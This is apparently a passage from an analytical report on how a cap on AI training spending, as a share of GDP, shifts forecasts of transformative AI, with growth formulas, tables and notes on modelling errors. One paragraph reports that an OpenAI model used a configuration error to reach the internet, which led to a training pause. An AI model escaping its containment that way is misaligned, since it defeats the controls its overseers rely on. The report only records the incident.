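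China's economy is roughly two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, so 0.4 percent of it is about $80 billion. Matching the American share would take around $400 billion a year. The Chinese state could probably direct that much money to AI if its leaders wanted to. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a long series of state technology programs, from the atomic bomb of 1964 to supercomputers, with mixed results. It also judged in 2024 that the United States and its partners led in advanced chips and that the United States had more total computing power. Electricity would be less of a problem. Chessen and Martell write that China adds generating capacity five times as fast as the United States, and they think America might lose a race between centralized megaprojects.

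In Saudi Arabia, 0.7 percent of GDP is only about $9 billion, and a training run at Cotra's cap would cost about a quarter of the country's GDP. But Gulf governments control large investment funds and cheap energy, so they could help pay for an American developer's data centers or host them, which would make them co-investors in that developer's run. Situational Awareness describes them offering power and sites in exchange for influence over AGI.

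The euro area's economy is roughly the size of China's, but it has no single government that could spend 1 percent of its output. A forecast of the largest training run depends mainly on the national outputs of the United States and China.

### Politics in 2026

A government able to spend 1 percent of GDP may still choose to spend almost nothing. No American program for building AGI has a budget close to what Epoch AI imagined, and only Congress can provide such a budget. In the autumn of 2026, Congress was struggling with routine spending. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that temporary government funding ran only to 11 December, and that before the elections the House had passed three of the year's twelve spending bills and the Senate none. Chessen and Martell, who want a national program, conceded in 2025 that it might seem unrealistic while the administration was trying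 to shrink the government.

The White House has encouraged companies to build. In June it told security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In August President Trump defended data center construction against growing opposition (Deutscher, 2026, *Trump defends AI data center buildout amid pushback*). Local opponents can delay particular sites, which raises costs and slows the supply of computing, but they don't control what a company spends elsewhere.

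In the second half of the year, many AI executives and researchers warned that development was moving too fast and that people might lose control of it. Trump doesn't share those fears and says that nobody can hold the technology back, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

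The accord is voluntary and one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its main commitments, including monitoring models for dangerous abilities, setting up an internal team to check the controls and hiring outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments limits how much a company may spend or how large a model it may train. An auditor's bad report could persuade a board to delay a training run, but the company would be free to ignore the report.

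Developers have voluntarily stopped training, though only briefly. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days. If the cost of the largest run doubles every year, an 11-day delay makes the largest run at any later date about 2 percent cheaper than it would have been.

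At the same growth rate, a one-year pause would halve that cost, and spending would still reach the old ceiling a year later. A forecaster who expects more pauses should therefore delay the spending curve but keep the same ceiling. A law or treaty that capped the size of training runs would set a real ceiling, possibly far below 1 percent of GDP, but nothing governments or companies agreed to in 2026 includes such a cap.

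### Passing one percent

The United States could probably pass Cotra's cap by the end of the decade if it pooled private computing. Suppose companies worldwide spend $400 billion on AI hardware in 2025, $680 billion in 2026 and $850 billion in 2027, and put 70 percent of it in the United States, for a total of about $1.35 trillion there. If one run used all of that hardware for nine months, the amortized cost would be about $200 billion. At rental prices, the run would cost about $400 billion, or 1.2 percent of 2027 GDP, so the government would need more than four-fifths of the hardware to reach 1 percent.

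It would also have to shut down most commercial AI for those nine months. The companies would want compensation for lost revenue on top of the rent. The disruption would be a bigger political obstacle than the budget.

Building a separate government system would take longer. A nine-month run at the cap needs about $1.1 trillion of hardware. A program funded at NASA's peak share of GDP would take more than five years to buy it, and the first chips would have worn out by then. At 3 percent of GDP a year, the program would take about a year and a half, but it would have to buy more hardware each year than the world bought in 2026.

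Pooling would require several hundred billion dollars from Congress, and either a new law or a court willing to read the allocation power very broadly. Engineers would have to make one training run work across dozens of sites that rival companies had built to different designs. If Congress acted in the second half of 2027 and the preparations took a year, a nine-month run could finish around the middle of 2029. That schedule is optimistic, since the preparatory experiments alone might take more than a year.

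None of this is likely unless officials believe that one enormous run would produce something decisive, that a rival is close to doing it first, and that the companies won't get there soon enough by themselves. In late 2026 the administration was relying on the companies. A state-funded run above 1 percent of economic output therefore seems possible as a response to a crisis, but unlikely before 2030. A DX rating for AI chips, or an appropriation of tens of billions of dollars for a single training system, would be reason to raise that probability.

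## Calculating how much the ceiling changes a forecast

A forecaster can turn a ceiling into dates in two steps. The first gives the year in which spending reaches the ceiling. The second compares the computation a developer can afford under the ceiling with the computation a transformative system needs. A tenfold change in the ceiling usually moves the forecast by a few years at most. But if chips and methods stop improving, that change can determine whether the system arrives this century.

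### When spending reaches the ceiling

A ceiling binds once it holds spending below its earlier trend. If the cost of the largest run and GDP both grow at steady rates:

years until the ceiling binds = ln(ceiling in dollars today ÷ cost of the largest run today) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of spending ÷ yearly growth factor of GDP)

Spending that grows 2.4-fold a year has a growth factor of 2.4, and GDP that grows 5 percent a year has a growth factor of 1.05. The formula divides the spending factor by the GDP factor because the ceiling rises with GDP while spending catches up with it.

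Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2026 and its cost grows 2.4-fold a year, while US GDP is $31.8 trillion and grows 5 percent a year in current dollars. A ceiling of 1 percent of GDP is then $318 billion, or 318 times the cost of the run. Dividing the natural logarithm of 318 (5.76) by that of 2.4 ÷ 1.05 (0.83) shows that spending reaches the ceiling in about seven years.

The table keeps the same starting cost and GDP. The slowest growth rate is Cotra's doubling every two years, with 2 percent inflation added. The others come from Poleg's chart, Cottier and colleagues, and Epoch AI's dashboard.

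| Ceiling, share of US GDP | 1.44-fold a year | 2-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.9 years | 5.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.3% | 14.4 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 18.2 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| 3% | 21.6 | 10.6 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 25.4 | 12.5 | 9.8 | 6.7 |

At 2.4-fold growth, a ceiling ten times as high delays the slowdown by 2.8 years. The growth rate has a larger effect. With the ceiling fixed at 1 percent, the slowdown comes about four years later at twofold growth than at 3.5-fold growth, and another nine years later at Cotra's rate.

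The starting cost is uncertain too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training a 2026 frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027, relying partly on a consultancy's figures. Starting from the known record of about $400 million adds 1.1 years to every entry in the 2.4-fold column, and starting from an unpublished run at $3.5 billion subtracts 1.5 years. GDP growth hardly affects this step, since at any rate between 2 and 8 percent, training cost reaches a 1 percent ceiling in 6.7 to 7.2 years.

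### What a tenfold higher ceiling buys

A forecaster can judge how much a tenfold higher spending ceiling matters by estimating how long cheaper chips and better methods would take to produce the same increase in effective compute.

Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of chips improves 1.35-fold a year, so a tenfold improvement would take 7.7 years. Methods have been improving faster, although estimates differ a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for initial training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. The study that produced the 1.5-fold figure also has an estimate for frontier scale, 2.5-fold a year.

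| Yearly progress in methods | Tenfold gain from methods alone | From methods and chips together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32-fold, about Cotra's rate | 8.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The last column shows roughly the longest delay that a tenfold lower ceiling can cause in a forecast, as long as chips and methods keep improving at the same pace. Once both ceilings bind, a developer under the lower one has a tenth as much computation as a developer under the higher one, so it reaches any given level 1.6 years later if methods improve threefold a year. Budget growth barely changes this delay.

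If spending grows 2.4-fold a year, price-performance 1.35-fold and the efficiency of methods threefold, effective compute grows 9.7-fold a year before spending reaches the ceiling and about 4.3-fold a year afterwards. The first figure is close to the 10.7-fold that John Crox calculated from Epoch AI's data in a review of Davidson's model. According to Astral Codex Ten, putting those data into the model moved its forecast date from 2043 to 2030, mainly because methods had improved threefold a year and the model had assumed about 1.3-fold. Changing the ceiling tenfold would have moved the date much less at current rates of progress.

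### When less computing also slows research

These delays assume that methods improve at the same speed whatever developers spend, which may be wrong, because researchers test new methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the connection. They assume that progress in methods depends on experimental computation and gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Over time this gives:

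growth rate of methods = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental computation

Here λ measures how strongly more experiments speed up progress, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and the growth rates are logarithmic. If computation grows half as fast, methods eventually improve half as fast.

In the running example, the ceiling cuts the growth of computation from 3.2-fold a year to 1.4-fold, which is about 30 percent of the former rate on a logarithmic scale. If methods slow in proportion, they improve about 1.4-fold a year instead of threefold. A tenfold lower ceiling then starts the slowdown 2.8 years earlier, and a developer with a distant target reaches it 6.6 years later, compared with 1.6 years later if methods kept improving threefold a year.

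Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. They used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, this slowdown delays systems that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and delays systems that complete them 80 percent of the time by seven years. The second delay is longer because more of the progress towards the 80 percent milestone falls in the slow period. The forecast dates are outdated because they are based on a past trend in which horizons doubled every seven months, and the evaluation group METR has since measured faster growth. The estimated delays are more useful, though they also depend on the old trend.

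The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes. They found that horizons rose with computation along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive. The test also can't show that experiments drive progress in methods, because the methods within each family were fixed.

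The 6.6-year figure may also overstate the effect of a ceiling on a single run. In the model, spending on experiments slows along with spending on training, but a developer that had hit the limit for one run could spend more on experiments. The model also excludes the possibility that AI systems do enough of the research to speed up progress without more computation. A forecaster unsure about these assumptions could reasonably treat 1.6 and 6.6 years as the ends of a range.

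### Three requirements

The effect of a ceiling depends on how much computation a transformative system needs. Cotra's requirements are in FLOP with 2020 methods, so the $1 billion run in the running example has to be converted to the same terms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at a cost of $40 million. If price-performance has improved 1.35-fold a year since GPT-4, $1 billion now buys about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With methods improving threefold a year for six years, that is worth about 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms.

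This is already a hundred times 10²⁸ FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for the center of Cotra's lowest requirement, which she based on the computation a human brain performs by age 32. The table uses three of her higher requirements. Two are for a neural network about as powerful as the brain, which needs about 10³² FLOP if it can learn from tasks that give feedback within seconds or minutes, and about 10³⁷ if useful feedback takes weeks or years. The third, 10⁴¹, is her estimate of the computation that nervous systems performed over all of evolution.

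Each entry is the number of years from 2026 until the required computation is affordable. In the rows where progress stops, computing prices rise with inflation afterwards, so a budget at the ceiling buys only 3 percent more computation each year.

| Requirement | Chips and methods | Ceiling 0.1% | Ceiling 1% | Ceiling 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² FLOP | Any of the cases below | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
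| 10³⁷ FLOP | Keep improving | 8.7 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| 10³⁷ FLOP | Methods slow with computation | 14.0 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 10³⁷ FLOP | Both stop improving after six years | More than 100 | About 60 | 8.9 |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | Keep improving | 15.1 | 13.5 | 11.9 |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | Methods slow with computation | 27.6 | 21.0 | 14.4 |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | Both stop improving after six years | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 100 |

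If the training requirement is 10³² FLOP, the ceiling does not change the forecast, because a developer can afford the run before spending reaches even 0.1 percent of GDP. The same is true of any requirement met before spending reaches the lowest plausible ceiling.

A requirement of 10³⁷ FLOP lies just past the point where a 1 percent ceiling binds. If chips and methods keep improving, raising the ceiling to 10 percent barely changes the forecast date. If they stop improving, a developer under the 1 percent ceiling reaches only about a fifth of the requirement. A 10 percent ceiling would let the developer close that gap within two years of the date when the 1 percent ceiling would have bound. If the ceiling stayed at 1 percent, economic growth of 3 percent a year would take more than half a century to close it.

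If progress continues, a higher ceiling makes 10⁴¹ FLOP affordable the full 1.6 or 6.6 years sooner, although 1.6 years is a small part of the total wait. If progress stops, none of the three ceilings makes that much compute affordable this century.

The ceiling therefore matters most to a forecaster who expects progress in chips and methods to fade and thinks the requirement is within about a factor of ten of what a developer could then afford. It is extreme to assume that this progress stops completely after six years, but chips and methods both eventually level off in Cotra's own model. After that, economic growth alone takes 78 years to increase what a developer can afford by a factor of ten.

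### What happens to Cotra's forecast

Cotra published her model as a spreadsheet in which users can change the ceiling. A simpler version, built from a few simple trends, reproduces much of the model's behavior. In the simpler version, spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, while the price of computation and the FLOP requirement each halve every two and a half years. Spending reaches a 1 percent ceiling around 2042.

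With these inputs, a developer can afford 10³² FLOP in 2037 under a ceiling of 1 or 10 percent, and in 2038 under 0.1 percent. It can afford 10³⁷ FLOP in 2050 under a ceiling of 10 percent, in 2054 under 1 percent and in 2058 under 0.1 percent. Each tenfold reduction in the ceiling delays the date by as much as four years because chips and methods improve more slowly in these inputs than recent estimates suggest.

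Cotra spreads her probability over many possible compute requirements, so the ceiling also changes her odds for a given year. Her best guess was an 18 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, and her model gives about 47 percent by 2050. In the simplified version, effective compute grows by about 4.5 orders of magnitude between those years, so each factor of ten adds 6 or 7 percentage points. A ceiling of 0.1 percent would lower the 2050 figure to about 40 percent, and a ceiling of 10 percent would raise it to 53 or 54. These interpolated figures show only the rough size of the effect. The 2036 figure would hardly move, because forecast spending barely reaches even the lowest ceiling by then.

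Cotra's uncertainty about her forecast was much wider. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022), she thought medians from 2040 to 2090 were defensible. For 2036, she thought any probability from 2 to 45 percent could be defensible. A user of her model would learn more by varying the requirement or the speed of progress in methods than by refining the ceiling. The growth rate of spending also has a large effect. Hadshar got only a 60 percent chance by 2100 using the forecasting tournament's inputs, which included much slower spending growth.

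### Mistakes in the calculation

The formula needs spending growth and GDP growth in the same kind of dollars. Published training costs are usually in current dollars, while economists usually adjust GDP growth for inflation. Mixing the two shifts the date the ceiling binds by only about two months if spending grows 2.4-fold a year, but can shift it by more than a year at Cotra's slower growth rate.

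The error gets worse after the ceiling binds. If a modeller lets the budget grow 5 percent a year in current dollars but measures FLOP per dollar in constant dollars, the model overstates the computation the budget can buy by a factor of 2.6 after fifty years. The simplest way to avoid this is to convert everything to one year's dollars before starting.

A second mistake is to use one fixed value for a highly uncertain input. Hobbhahn criticized Cotra's model for using single numbers for the halving times of computing prices and of the FLOP requirement, which made its results overconfident. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal analysis using full distributions might have shown how much the forecast depended on progress in methods. As it was, the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

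A single ceiling can mislead in the same way. A forecaster might give equal odds to ceilings of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, expect progress to stop after six years and think the requirement is 10³⁷ FLOP. The 1 percent ceiling alone gives a wait of about 60 years, but using all three gives a one-in-three chance that the computation is affordable in less than nine years. Averaging the ceilings first doesn't help, because the average, 3.7 percent, again gives a single date.

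The inputs should also vary together. If AI earns a lot of money, spending will probably grow faster and investors will probably accept a higher ceiling. A simulation that draws the growth rate and the ceiling independently will produce too few very early dates and too few very late ones.

Many models also hold GDP growth fixed, which leaves out the possibility that AI raises output and the extra output pays for more computing. If growth rose from 3 to 10 percent a year after inflation, the economy would grow tenfold in 24 years instead of 78. That would shorten many of the longest waits in the table. It would have much less effect on a forecast in which methods improve threefold a year, because better methods would provide a tenfold gain in about two years.

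So far there is little sign of faster growth in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three. AI companies already have a similar loop, in which growing revenue pays for more chips. This can make spending reach the ceiling sooner, but it doesn't raise the ceiling, which depends on GDP. A modeller who includes faster economic growth should tie it to what AI can do at each point in the simulation. If growth is set by calendar year instead, simulations with slow AI progress will include faster growth that AI didn't cause.

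Finally, twice the money may not buy twice the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that a training run in the $10 billion to $100 billion bracket will use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and that one in the $100 billion to $1 trillion bracket will use 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If both runs fall at the same point in their brackets, ten times the money buys 4.5 times the computation. The brackets are too wide to establish that ratio, but a buyer who wanted a large share of the world's chips could easily face terms that bad.

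With that exchange rate, a tenfold higher ceiling would bring a distant date forward by about one year instead of 1.6. If spending grew 2.4-fold a year, the quantity of chips in a run would grow only about 1.8-fold a year, so progress would also be slower before spending reaches the ceiling. A model that ignores this difference in growth will give dates that are too early even if its ceiling is right.
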